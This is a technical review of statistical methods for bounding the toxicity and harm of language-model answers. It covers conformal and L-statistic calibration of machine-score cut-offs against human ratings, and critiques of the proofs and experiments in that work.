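*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied these bounds to language models. Instead of a cut-off, the developer chooses a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every user's message. The procedure computes an upper bound on the risk for each candidate prompt and returns those whose bound is within the target. As in Learn Then Test, the developer can then use the same data to pick the most helpful of these.

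In the main experiment, Flan-T5-XXL, with 11.3 billion parameters, answered user queries from Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. Detoxify, an automated classifier, scored each answer's toxicity, and a separate reward model scored its helpfulness. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries. They used the Berk–Jones bound and required VaR at 0.925 to be at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, so that at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less.

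The system prompt with the highest average reward violated the limit on held-out queries, while the best prompt among those that passed the test stayed within it. The two prompts were quite similar. The first asked the chatbot to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second asked it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. With the first prompt, the answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster and kill everyone on it. With the second, the model refused the same request.

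The guarantee still places no limit on the toxicity scores of 75 answers in every 1,000. The same Berk–Jones curve would also have given a bound on CVaR. With 3,500 queries, about 260 observations lie beyond the 0.925 quantile, so the maximum loss would not have made up most of that bound.

Zollo and colleagues also tried other risk measures. For code written by CodeLlama-7b, they bounded the average failure rate using 500 calibration problems. The Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's, gave a bound close to the observed rate. For summaries of patients' questions, they limited the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the loss falls across cases, to 0.33. The system prompt they selected did not produce the best summaries on average, so they gave up some average quality for a more even distribution of errors.

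Another experiment tested whether a bound still holds when users become hostile. Ordinary queries gave a bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity, but the actual median slightly exceeded it, at 0.00083, on queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Zollo and colleagues corrected for the difference by reweighting 40,000 scored ordinary queries to resemble 38,961 unscored hostile ones. The corrected bound, 0.0154, held, but it was nearly 19 times the actual value. It also applied to the median, which is much easier to estimate than the tail.

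All the toxicity figures in these experiments are machine scores. Comparing 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries means scoring 70,000 answers, and few developers could pay people to do that. The guarantee therefore limits Detoxify's score, not the human rating, and a dangerous answer counts as harmless if Detoxify gives it a low score.

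## 2025: Choosing a cut-off on the machine score from human ratings

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Chen and colleagues presented a method whose guarantee applies to the human rating rather than the classifier's score. The machine score only filters outputs, and the developer uses the human ratings in the calibration set to measure how much harm gets through at each λ. The method treats the model as a black box and requires no retraining.

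### One loss for each prompt

For each calibration prompt x, the developer samples several answers from the model. These form the candidate set C(x). Each candidate y has a machine score m(y) and a human rating h(y), and the loss at cut-off λ is the worst human rating among the candidates that pass:

$$L(\lambda;x)=\max\{h(y):\ y\in C(x),\ m(y)<\lambda\}.$$

If no candidate passes, the system refuses and the loss is 0. Suppose a prompt has four candidates.

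| Candidate | Machine score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At λ = 0.2 only A passes, and the loss is 0. At λ = 0.4 B passes as well, and the loss is 0.4. At λ = 0.6 C also passes, but the loss stays at 0.4 because people find C milder than B even though its machine score is higher. At λ = 0.9 everything passes and the loss is 0.9.

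The loss uses the worst rating among the candidates that pass, even though the user sees only one answer, because the argument of Bates and colleagues holds only if the risk never falls as the cut-off loosens. The rating of the answer shown could fall. Suppose the user sees the first sampled candidate that passes, and the model produced C before B, and both before A and D. At λ = 0.4 the user would see B, rated 0.4, and at λ = 0.6 the user would see C, rated 0.1. Using the worst rating also lets the developer show any candidate that passes, such as the most helpful one, because its rating cannot exceed the worst.

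This freedom takes a lot of human labour. The sample size n counts prompts, but people have to rate every candidate answer to know the loss at every cut-off. With 1,000 prompts and 32 candidates each, that is 32,000 answers. The developer can avoid some of this work by sending answers to the annotators in order of machine score, lowest first, and stopping when the search for λ stops, because answers with higher machine scores don't affect the result.

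The method also needs ratings on an absolute scale, but many developers mostly have preference data, in which people say which of two answers they prefer. Chen and colleagues think the method could be adapted to preference data by using averages over pairs of observations (U-statistics), but they leave this for later work.

### The estimate and its margin

At a given cut-off the developer sorts the n losses, X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎, and estimates the distortion risk by the L-statistic

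$$\hat R_\psi(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\psi\big(\tfrac{i}{n}\big)-\psi\big(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\big)\Big]X_{(i)},$$

where ψ(p) is the total weight on the levels up to p. For CVaR, ψ(p) = max(p − β, 0)/(1 − β). The ten losses from the earlier example (six zeros, then 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9) again give 0.7 at β = 0.8.

The estimate can be too low by chance, so the developer adds a margin based on the normal distribution:

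$$\hat R^{+}_\psi(\lambda)=\hat R_\psi(\lambda)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here z is the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and σ̂(λ)/√n is the estimated standard error of the L-statistic.

For CVaR the standard error is easy to compute. The developer replaces every loss below the VaR with the VaR itself, takes the ordinary variance of the resulting numbers, and divides by (1 − β)²:

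$$\sigma^2(\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\max\{X,\ \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\}\big)}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The replacement makes sense because how far a loss falls below the VaR doesn't affect CVaR. The division is needed because the tail average includes only a share 1 − β of the prompts.

In the ten-prompt example the VaR is 0.2, so eight of the adjusted losses are 0.2 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.9. Their variance is 0.048, and dividing by 0.2² gives σ² = 1.2, so σ is about 1.10. If 1,000 rated prompts had losses in the same proportions, the margin would be 1.645 × 1.10/√1,000, or 0.057, and the upper bound on CVaR would be 0.757. The two-sided DKW band gives an upper bound of 0.807 on the same data. The normal margin, unlike the band, applies to only one distortion measure, which the developer has to choose beforehand.

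The last step applies the rule of Bates and colleagues with the new bound in place of theirs. λ̂ is the largest cut-off such that the bound is at most α at that cut-off and at every smaller one. The following invented figures illustrate the rule for four cut-offs, with 1,000 rated prompts, β = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a target of α = 0.25.

| Cut-off λ | Estimated CVaR | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
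| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.212 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.247 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.052 | 0.272 |

The developer chooses 0.4. At 0.5 the estimate is below the target, but the upper bound is not. The rule also requires every smaller cut-off to pass, which matters because the bound can fall again at larger cut-offs. When the milder losses rise towards the tail, the adjusted losses become more alike and the margin shrinks. A cut-off of 0.6 might then have a bound of 0.249, but the rule would still exclude it because 0.5 fails.

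### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers prompts drawn i.i.d. and a risk that rises continuously and strictly with the cut-off. The losses must be bounded and have a density that is positive over their whole range. Under these conditions,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \mathbb{P}\big(R_\psi(\hat\lambda)>\alpha\big)\le\delta.$$

This is a high-probability guarantee in the limit of many rated prompts.

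The proof begins with a single quantile at a fixed cut-off. Let q be the true 0.9-quantile of the loss, and suppose that by chance 92% of the sampled losses fall below q. The sample quantile will then be too low, by roughly 0.02 divided by the density of the losses near q. In general,

$$\hat F_n^{-1}(p)-F^{-1}(p)\approx\frac{p-\hat F_n(q_p)}{f(q_p)},$$

where q with index p is the true p-quantile and f is the density. Statisticians call this the Bahadur–Kiefer representation. Its error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−3/4), faster than the n^(−1/2) of the deviation itself, so it vanishes from the limit.

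The right-hand side is an ordinary average over prompts, because F̂ₙ at q is just the share of prompts with a loss of at most q. A weighted combination of such averages over all levels p is again an average over prompts, so the central limit theorem applies. The L-statistic is therefore approximately normal around the true risk, with variance σ²/n, where

$$\sigma^2=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\min(p,p')-pp'}{f(q_p)\,f(q_{p'})}\,d\psi(p)\,d\psi(p').$$

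The numerator is the covariance between a prompt's loss falling below the p-quantile and the same loss falling below the p′-quantile.

Densities are hard to estimate, but they cancel if one integrates over losses instead of levels:

$$\sigma^2=\int\!\!\int\psi'(F(r))\,\psi'(F(s))\,\big[F(\min(r,s))-F(r)F(s)\big]\,dr\,ds.$$

Replacing F with the observed distribution function gives an estimate that converges to σ². For CVaR, an identity of Hoeffding's reduces this integral to the variance formula above. At any fixed cut-off, the probability that the upper bound lies below the true risk therefore tends to δ.

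The rest of the argument follows Bates and colleagues and concerns λ*, the cut-off at which the true risk is exactly α. The chosen cut-off can have a risk above α only if the bound at λ* is too low, and the probability of this tends to δ. The normal approximation therefore only has to be good at λ*.

The theorem assumes i.i.d. data, so it applies only to a stable population of prompts. The same four researchers write in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) that guarantees from L-statistics do not extend to data that drift or that an adversary chooses.

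### Two errors in the preprint's variance formulas

The observed distribution function is constant between one sorted loss and the next, so the integral for σ² turns into a finite sum:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\psi'\big(\tfrac in\big)\psi'\big(\tfrac jn\big)\Big[\tfrac{\min(i,j)}{n}-\tfrac{ij}{n^2}\Big]\big(X_{(i+1)}-X_{(i)}\big)\big(X_{(j+1)}-X_{(j)}\big).$$

The last two factors are the gaps between neighbouring losses. For the ten prompts, only the gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 at the top of the list contribute to the sum, which is 1.2, the same result as the simple CVaR formula gives.

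In the 2025 preprint of the paper, equation (3) is supposed to equal this integral, but it contains no losses, so it can't be right. It gives the same variance for the ten prompts as for ten prompts that all have a loss of 0.3, although in the second case the gaps are 0 and the variance should be too. It also gives the same result if the ratings move from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale, when σ should grow a hundredfold. The appendix contains the correct integral, so the theorem is unaffected, but a developer who programs equation (3) as printed gets a margin that doesn't depend on the ratings.

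The appendix also makes a mistake in deriving the CVaR formula. It replaces each loss X with max(X, β), but the next line of the proof requires max(X, VaR). The level β and the VaR are both between 0 and 1, so a program with this mistake would run without an error message. For the ten prompts at β = 0.8, it would change nine of the losses to 0.8 and leave the tenth at 0.9. The estimate of σ would fall from 1.10 to 0.15, and the margin would be about a seventh of its correct size.

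### A limit theorem applied to a few hundred ratings

Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit as n grows, and it gives no rate at which the failure probability approaches δ. It therefore doesn't provide the finite-sample guarantees they promise in their introduction.

A normal approximation works poorly when harms are rare. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1, and the share of prompts with a loss of 1 rises smoothly with the cut-off. The target for CVaR at 0.9 is 0.05, which allows a loss of 1 on at most 0.5% of prompts. With 200 rated prompts, the calibration set contains one harmful prompt on average at λ*, but the chance that it contains none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case the estimate and the observed variance are both 0, so the margin and the upper bound are also 0, and the developer goes on past λ*.

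| Rated prompts | Harmful prompts at λ* for which the bound still passes | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000 | up to 2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | up to 39 | about 6% |

The stated failure probability is 5% in every row. With 200 prompts, some of the failures are also large. A cut-off at which 1% of prompts are harmful has a true CVaR of 0.1. The probability that a calibration set contains no harmful prompt at that cut-off is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. So in at least 13% of calibration sets, the developer ends up with at least twice the target risk.

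Conformal risk control and the DKW and Berk–Jones bounds all make some allowance for unseen harm. The normal margin makes none, which is one reason it is tighter. Graded ratings with many distinct values in the tail would suit it better than zeros and ones. Later methods, including those of Yeh and colleagues and *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (Esfeh, Yan and colleagues, 2026), aim to provide tail guarantees for finite samples.

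### Ratings that come in steps

The theorem also assumes that losses have a continuous distribution with positive density everywhere. Real ratings violate this, since annotators use a few fixed grades and give most answers the lowest. Averaging over several annotators makes the steps finer, but many ratings are still exactly 0. The losses would violate the assumption even if ratings were continuous, because the method assigns a loss of exactly 0 to every prompt the system refuses, which may be most prompts at a strict cut-off.

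How much tied losses matter depends on the step of the argument and on the risk measure. Computing the L-statistic only requires sorting the losses, so ties do no harm there. But the Bahadur–Kiefer representation divides by the density, which doesn't exist for a distribution concentrated on a few values.

A different proof recovers most of the result for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev express CVaR as the minimum over t of an average, and Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula to define the CVaR of a finite list of losses. For each t, the average is approximately normal whether or not the losses have a density. If a single value of t attains the population minimum, the sample minimum is approximately normal too, with the same variance as before.

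The exception is a population in which exactly a share β of prompts lies at or below some rating and there is a gap before the next rating. The ten prompts at β = 0.8 are an example, and every t from 0.2 to 0.5 attains the minimum. In such a population, the estimated CVaR tends to be too low by an amount that shrinks no faster than the margin does, so the failure probability can stay above δ. Large populations should rarely meet this condition exactly, but those that nearly meet it will behave similarly at moderate sample sizes.

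For VaR, the variance is β(1 − β)/f², where f is the density of the losses at the quantile. Chen and colleagues estimate this variance by bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new samples from the observed losses and measuring how much the quantile varies. Suppose ratings come in steps of 0.1, β is 0.9 and the target is 0.29. As the cut-off rises, the true VaR jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 at the point where exactly 90% of prompts have a loss of at most 0.2. Just beyond this point the cut-off is unsafe, but the sample quantile is still 0.2 in about half of all calibration sets. In those sets the bootstrap quantiles are a mixture of 0.2 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05. The upper bound is therefore at most 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.05, or 0.282, which is below the target, so the unsafe cut-off passes. The failure probability is close to one half however many prompts people rate. The theorem excludes this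 case by requiring a continuous risk. A developer who wants to control VaR with graded ratings is better off with the exact binomial bound, which doesn't require a density.

Discrete machine scores are less of a problem. Many automated judges give whole-number grades, for example from 1 to 10, so the risk jumps from one cut-off to the next and may never equal α. The proof still works with the first unsafe cut-off on the list in place of λ*, as in fixed sequence testing.

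### A machine score unrelated to harm

The proof doesn't assume any relationship between the machine score and the human rating. The developer observes the human-rated loss at each cut-off directly, so the guarantee holds, in the same asymptotic sense, for any scorer. A bad scorer still has drawbacks, as an extreme case shows.

Suppose each prompt has 20 candidates, and each candidate independently has a 4% chance of a human rating of 1 and otherwise a rating of 0. The machine score is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the answer. The target is a CVaR at 0.9 of at most 0.25, so at most 2.5% of prompts may have a harmful candidate that passes. At cut-off λ this share is

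$$1-(1-0.04\lambda)^{20},$$

which reaches 2.5% at λ = 0.032. Even with an unlimited calibration set, the developer can therefore let only about one answer in 32 through. On 53% of prompts no candidate passes, and the system refuses.

The guarantee holds, but the answers that pass are no safer than before, and 4% of them are harmful. The risk is lower only because the system answers less often. It answers 47% of prompts, and 4% of 47% is 1.9%, which corresponds to a CVaR of 0.19. With a scorer that perfectly separated harmful from harmless answers, the system would refuse only if all 20 candidates were harmful.

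A scorer that ranks answers in reverse is worse still. If the harmful answers have the lowest machine scores, they pass first as the developer raises the cut-off. The developer stops when about 2.5% of prompts have a passing candidate. The system then meets its target even though it refuses more than 97% of prompts and gives harmful answers to the rest.

Chen and colleagues find two defects in automated scores: they lack a fixed scale, and they rank outputs differently from people. A cut-off addresses only the first. In the example with four candidates, C has a higher machine score than B both before and after calibration, so no λ lets C through while blocking B. The claim in their abstract that the framework "ensures the alignment of humans and machines" therefore overstates what calibration does.

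They also sketch a way to give the whole scale a meaning. The cut-off depends on the target, so one can write it as λ̂(α) and run the calibration for many targets. The new score of an answer with machine score r would be

$$\min\{\alpha:\ \hat\lambda(\alpha)\ge r\},$$

the smallest target at which the answer still passes. An answer with a new score of 0.2 would pass in any system calibrated to a risk of 0.2 or more. This would help with the chatbot whose toxicity score of 0.85 meant different things in different settings, provided that the developer calibrates separately for each setting. The new score never reverses the order of two answers, though, so it leaves the ranking as it was. Chen and colleagues leave its theory for future research, and the theorem covers only a single α fixed in advance.

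### The cost of sampling until an answer passes

A chatbot that refuses half its prompts is not much use, so the developer may prefer to ask the model again. Chen and colleagues recommend sampling answers one at a time and showing the first whose machine score is below λ̂. If each answer to a prompt passes with probability p, the number of samples has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The sampling cost is the average of this over prompts:

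$$\mathrm{Cost}(\hat\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}\big(m(y)<\hat\lambda\mid x\big)}\right].$$

If answers pass with probability 0.9 on 90% of prompts and 0.05 on the other 10%, the average number of samples needed per prompt is 0.9 × 1/0.9 + 0.1 × 1/0.05 = 1 + 2 = 3. The second group accounts for two thirds of the samples. Averaging the pass probabilities first gives 0.815, which leads to an underestimate of 1/0.815 ≈ 1.23 samples per prompt.

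The average number of samples is also very sensitive to prompts on which almost nothing passes. If one prompt in a thousand has a pass probability of 1 in 10,000, it adds 10 samples to the average. If any prompt in the population has a pass probability of 0, the average is infinite, because the system never stops sampling for that prompt.

Such prompts make it hard to estimate the expected number of samples needed to get a passing answer. Chen and colleagues propose estimating each pass probability from repeated samples on a separate set of prompts. With 40 samples per prompt, the smallest estimated probability above zero is 1/40, so no prompt can contribute more than 40 to a finite estimate of the expected number. A prompt with a pass probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always have no passing answer among its 40 samples, which makes its estimated number infinite. Leaving that prompt out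 would make the overall estimate far too low.

### Does the guarantee cover unlimited sampling?

The theorem is about the worst rating in a finite set of candidates, and it covers whichever passing candidate the system shows. Sampling from the model until an output passes is a different procedure.

The first is how the candidate sets are built. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues admitted only answers with low perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model), dropped answers that resembled earlier ones, and stopped at 32 candidates. Unfiltered sampling can produce a kind of answer the annotators never saw, such as a garbled one that gets a low machine score.

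The second, more serious reason is that calibration counts a prompt on which no candidate passes as a refusal, with a loss of 0. In use, the system keeps sampling and eventually shows an answer to that prompt, with whatever harm it contains. With the random machine score, λ = 0.032 and a refusal after 20 failures, CVaR at 0.9 was 0.19. With unlimited sampling, every prompt gets an answer, and 4% of the answers are harmful, the same share as with no filter. CVaR is then 0.4, well above the target of 0.25, and the system draws about 32 samples per prompt.

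The same problem can arise with a good scorer. Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless. On the other 10%, the scorer blocks 99% of answers, but those that pass have a human rating of 0.9. With 32 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³², or 27.5%. In calibration, 2.75% of all prompts therefore have a loss of 0.9, and CVaR at level 0.9 is 0.25. With 6,000 rated prompts, the margin is about 0.03, so the cut-off would normally meet a target of 0.3. Under unlimited sampling, every dangerous prompt eventually gets an answer rated 0.9, and CVaR is 0.9.

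Calibration also errs in the other direction, towards caution, because it uses the worst passing candidate while the user sees only the first. On prompts with many passing answers, the worst may be much more harmful than the first. In ordinary use this caution could outweigh the effect of the missing refusals, but the theorem doesn't establish that it will.

The developer can fix this by generating candidates in use exactly as in calibration, with the same filters and the same limit, and having the system refuse if none passes within the limit. The system can still stop at the first candidate that passes, because that answer belongs to the set whose worst rating the developer calibrated. With pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 as before, a limit of 32 and no other filters, the limit reduces the average from 3 samples per prompt to 2.6, and the system refuses 1.9% of prompts.

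## 2025: The toxicity experiment and its stand-in for human raters

Chen and colleagues tested their method on toxic text, using the Detoxify classifier's scores in place of human ratings. Retrained copies of Detoxify supplied the machine scores. The experiment therefore measures how well a cut-off on the copies' scores controls the original classifier's scores.

### Prompts, answers and targets

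The researchers drew 10,000 prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings for testing how readily a model produces toxic text. LLaMA 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, generated 40 answers to each prompt, or 400,000 in all.

To become a candidate, an answer needed a perplexity below 2.61 and a ROUGE-L score (a measure of shared word sequences) of at most 0.26 against the other candidates for that prompt. Each prompt could have at most 32 candidates. The perplexity and ROUGE-L limits are the medians over all generated answers, so the perplexity filter alone removed about half of them, and the average prompt kept at most 20 candidates. The experiment therefore measured toxicity only in the more predictable half of the model's answers.

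Each run used a random 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the other 40% to measure the realised risk and the amount of sampling required. The confidence level was 0.95 throughout. Chen and colleagues controlled both CVaR and VaR, at tail levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and at targets from 0.15 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05.

They picked this range of targets by dropping the worst losses and computing the CVaR of the rest. The CVaR was about 0.81 without the worst 1%, about 0.36 without the worst 10% and about 0.14 without the worst 20%. So toxicity is common in this benchmark, and at β = 0.9 the tail holds 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts. A normal approximation should do well with that much data, but it is weakest on rare harms with few ratings, which the experiment doesn't test.

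### Detoxify in place of people

To get machine scores that disagreed with Detoxify, Chen and colleagues retrained it on a biased subset of the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, keeping only the most and least toxic ones. Training on the most extreme 15%, 30% and 70% of comments gave three scorers. Their Spearman correlations with the original Detoxify, over all candidate answers, were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The scorer with the 0.57 correlation was worse than the original at recognising toxicity, with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 against 0.97. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

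These details come from the February 2025 preprint. The conference version has the same abstract, which does not mention ratings by people. In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues again used Detoxify as the "human annotator", this time for answers from Llama 3.2-3B, and described the benchmark they reused from 2025 as "semi-synthetic".

The substitution is reasonable for comparing statistical bounds, which require only two sets of numbers that disagree. It is less informative about human raters. The machine scorers started as copies of the "human" rater, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If Detoxify gives a low score to an insult in coded language, its retrained copy probably will too, and the experiment counts this as agreement that the answer is harmless. A real annotator might rate the same answer 0.9. A high human rating with a low machine score is the most dangerous kind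 of disagreement, and this design is likely to understate it.

Detoxify also scored the answers without the prompts. "Yes, that would work" is harmless by itself but not as a reply to a question about poisoning someone. Detoxify gives a text the same score every time, while human ratings vary from person to person and over time. Human ratings also come in steps, while Detoxify's scale is nearly continuous. The normal margin for VaR works poorly with stepped ratings, so the experiment's good results for VaR don't carry over to human ratings.

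Chen and colleagues could have used human ratings at no extra cost, because up to ten people had rated each of the 2 million comments in the Jigsaw dataset. They could have grouped the comments into artificial candidate sets and calibrated against the average ratings, although the comments were written by people rather than a language model.

### Realised risk and sampling cost

With all three bounds (L-statistic, Berk–Jones and DKW), the average realised CVaR on the test prompts stayed below the target for every scorer and tail level. The L-statistic bound came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per accepted answer, followed by Berk–Jones and then DKW. As β rose, the realised CVaR fell further below the target under the two older bounds, while the gap under the L-statistic bound stayed nearly constant. The VaR results were similar, except that Chen and colleagues describe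 the realised VaR under the L-statistic method as "extremely close" to the target. The preprint shows the realised risks and the number of samples per accepted answer only in plots.

The effect of β follows from the formulas. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1, 6,000 prompts have ratings, and the target for CVaR is 0.25. A cut-off passes only if the CVaR on the calibration data is no higher than the following value for each β.

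| Tail level β | L-statistic | Two-sided DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.215 |
| 0.75 | 0.230 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.219 | 0.075 |

At β = 0.9 the DKW band is too wide for the experiment's lowest target, 0.15, so the system has to refuse every prompt.

The number of samples needed fell as the correlation between the two scores rose, at every tail level and for both CVaR and VaR. This is expected, but the trend is based on three scorers, all made from the same classifier in the same way.

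The L-statistic bound looked much looser in the 2026 paper, where Chen and colleagues calibrated a fixed cut-off on only 1,000 samples, with β = 0.85 and a target of 0.1. The realised CVaR was well below the target, and they called the system "severely overly conservative". The smaller sample explains part of this. With 1,000 prompts, the normal margin takes up about a third of the target for 0–1 losses and less for graded losses. The rest of the gap must have another cause, which the paper doesn't identify.

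### Fifteen runs and a 5% failure rate

The guarantee limits how often calibration fails, so a direct test would count the runs in which the risk exceeded the target. Chen and colleagues instead plot the average risk across runs, plus or minus one standard error. That average can be below the target even if the risk exceeded it in many runs.

The experiment included 15 runs each of the L-statistic and DKW methods. With so few runs, even a count of failures would have been weak evidence of the failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in 15 independent runs is 46% if the true failure rate is 5%, and still 21% if the rate is 10%, twice what the theorem allows. It takes 59 runs without a failure to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

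The experiment includes only three Berk–Jones runs because the method's critical value takes a long time to compute. But that value depends only on the number of prompts and δ, so one computation would have been enough for all the runs.

The test set adds noise of its own. With 4,000 test prompts, the measured risk can exceed the target when the true risk does not. For a normal margin calibrated on 6,000 prompts, the chance that the measured risk lands above the target is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds

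$$1.645\times\sqrt{\frac{4{,}000}{10{,}000}}\approx 1.04,$$

which is about 15%. A method with a true failure rate of exactly 5% should therefore appear to fail in about two runs out of 15.

A count of failed runs could still have caught a large error, such as a margin computed from the wrong formula. The preprint's pseudocode computes the margin from equation (3), the variance formula that leaves out the losses. The preprint also contains the correct formula for CVaR but doesn't specify which one the experiment's program used. With 6,000 prompts, β = 0.9 and a target of 0.25, equation (3) as printed gives a margin of 0.004, while the correct margin for 0–1 losses is about 0.03. With the smaller margin, the true risk would exceed the target in more than 40% of calibration sets, so about seven of 15 runs would appear to fail instead of two.

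### High correlation, wrong answers blocked

Chen and colleagues measure how much the two scores disagree using their rank correlation over all candidate answers. Most of those answers are harmless, so the correlation mainly reflects how the scorers rank answers that don't need blocking.

In a hypothetical set of ten answers to one prompt, nine are mild, with human ratings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09, and one is dangerous, with a rating of 0.9. Scorer A ranks the mild answers in the correct order but places the dangerous one in the middle. Scorer B ranks the mild answers in reverse order but gives the dangerous one the highest score.

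| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, from lowest to highest machine score | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, **0.9**, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, **0.9** |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.82 | −0.45 |
| Mild answers that pass if the cut-off blocks the dangerous one | 4 | 9 |

Scorer B is the better filter by far, despite its negative correlation.

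Rarer harms make the correlation even less informative. Suppose a scorer ranks 990 of 1,000 answers in perfect order but gives the ten most harmful ones the ten lowest scores. Its rank correlation with human ratings is 0.94, higher than that of any scorer in the experiment, but any cut-off that lets answers through includes at least one of those ten.

The three retrained scorers probably didn't behave like this. Training on a larger share of the comments seems to have improved their agreement with Detoxify across the whole range, including the worst answers, and the cost fell accordingly. A developer comparing judges from different companies can't assume that a judge with a higher correlation also agrees better on the worst answers, so the share of the worst-rated answers that score below a given cut-off is more useful than the correlation.

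### The cost of real ratings

Human raters would have had to rate up to 192,000 answers for calibration, up to 32 for each of 6,000 prompts. The perplexity filter probably reduces this to 120,000 or fewer. Measuring the realised risk on the other 4,000 prompts would have required rating up to 128,000 more. With one rater per answer and half a minute per rating, 192,000 answers would take 1,600 hours.

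One rater per answer is unlikely to be enough, because the loss for a prompt is the worst rating in its candidate set, so a single careless rating can determine it. Suppose every answer is harmless, each prompt has 20 candidates, and raters mistakenly give one answer in 200 the maximum rating of 1. Then 9.5% of prompts have a loss of 1, and CVaR at 0.9 is 0.95. If three people rate each answer and the developer averages their ratings, most answers with a mistaken rating average 0.33, but 26% of prompts contain at least one such answer, and CVaR is still about 0.34. With ten raters per answer, CVaR falls to about 0.12, which is below every target in the experiment, but the developer would need up to 1.92 million ratings in total.

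Such mistakes make calibration too strict. The guarantee still holds, because it is defined by the ratings, but the mistakes can force a system to refuse harmless answers. Detoxify makes no random mistakes, so the amount of sampling in the experiment doesn't account for them.

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings faces a very different situation from the experiment's. With 32 answers per prompt and one rater per answer, those ratings cover 31 prompts, and the worst tenth of them is about three.

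## October 2025 to September 2026: Tail guarantees from small calibration sets

Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee only in the limit of many rated prompts, so a developer with a few hundred ratings can't rely on it. Two later methods are designed to give guarantees that hold for a calibration set of any size. In October 2025 Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control from the mean to CVaR, but their guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets. In September 2026 Shi and colleagues published Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control (OQRC), which is designed to give a high-probability guarantee.

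### A threshold fixed before calibration

Conformal risk control works only for averages, but by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula CVaR is the smallest average, over all thresholds t, of a transformed loss:

$$\tilde L_t=t+\frac{\max(L-t,\,0)}{1-\beta}.$$

Yeh and colleagues fix one t before looking at the calibration set and apply conformal risk control to the transformed losses. If B is the largest possible loss, the largest possible transformed loss is t + (B − t)/(1 − β). The developer adds one imaginary prompt with that loss and takes the highest cut-off at which the average is still within the target:

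$$\hat\lambda=\sup\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde L_{i,t}(\lambda)+t+\frac{B-t}{1-\beta}\Big]\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The proof applies the conformal risk control theorem to the transformed losses. For a fixed t, the transformed loss never falls as the original loss rises, so it never falls as the cut-off rises either. The transformed losses are also exchangeable if the original ones are. By the theorem, the next prompt's expected transformed loss at λ̂ is at most α. CVaR is never larger than this expectation, so it is also at most α.

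The threshold t must not depend on the calibration ratings. If the developer picked the t that minimized the calibration average, the transformed losses of the rated prompts would tend to be lower than that of the next prompt, and exchangeability would fail. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing t on a separate set of losses, taking the value that gives the highest cut-off there. For harm ratings, this need not require extra human ratings. Any t that is independent of the calibration ratings is valid, so the developer can choose it by treating the machine scores of some other prompts as if they were human ratings. A bad choice makes the cut-off too strict but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

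The same argument applies to the *optimized certainty equivalents*, a wider family of risk measures that replace the scaled excess over t with another convex function. This family includes the mean and the entropic risk measure.

In the paper, δ is the tail level β and not a failure probability.

### 799 prompts without serious harm

The imaginary prompt counts for much more than it does when the target is the mean, because its excess over t is divided by 1 − β. Suppose the largest possible rating is 1, the target is a CVaR at 0.99 of at most 0.3, and the developer has fixed t = 0.2. At some cut-off, every loss in the calibration set is at most 0.2. Each real prompt then has a transformed loss of exactly 0.2, and the imaginary one has 0.2 + 0.8/0.01 = 80.2. The condition becomes

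$$0.2+\frac{80}{n+1}\le 0.3,$$

so n must be at least 799. With 798 rated prompts the cut-off fails, even though nobody has seen a loss above 0.2.

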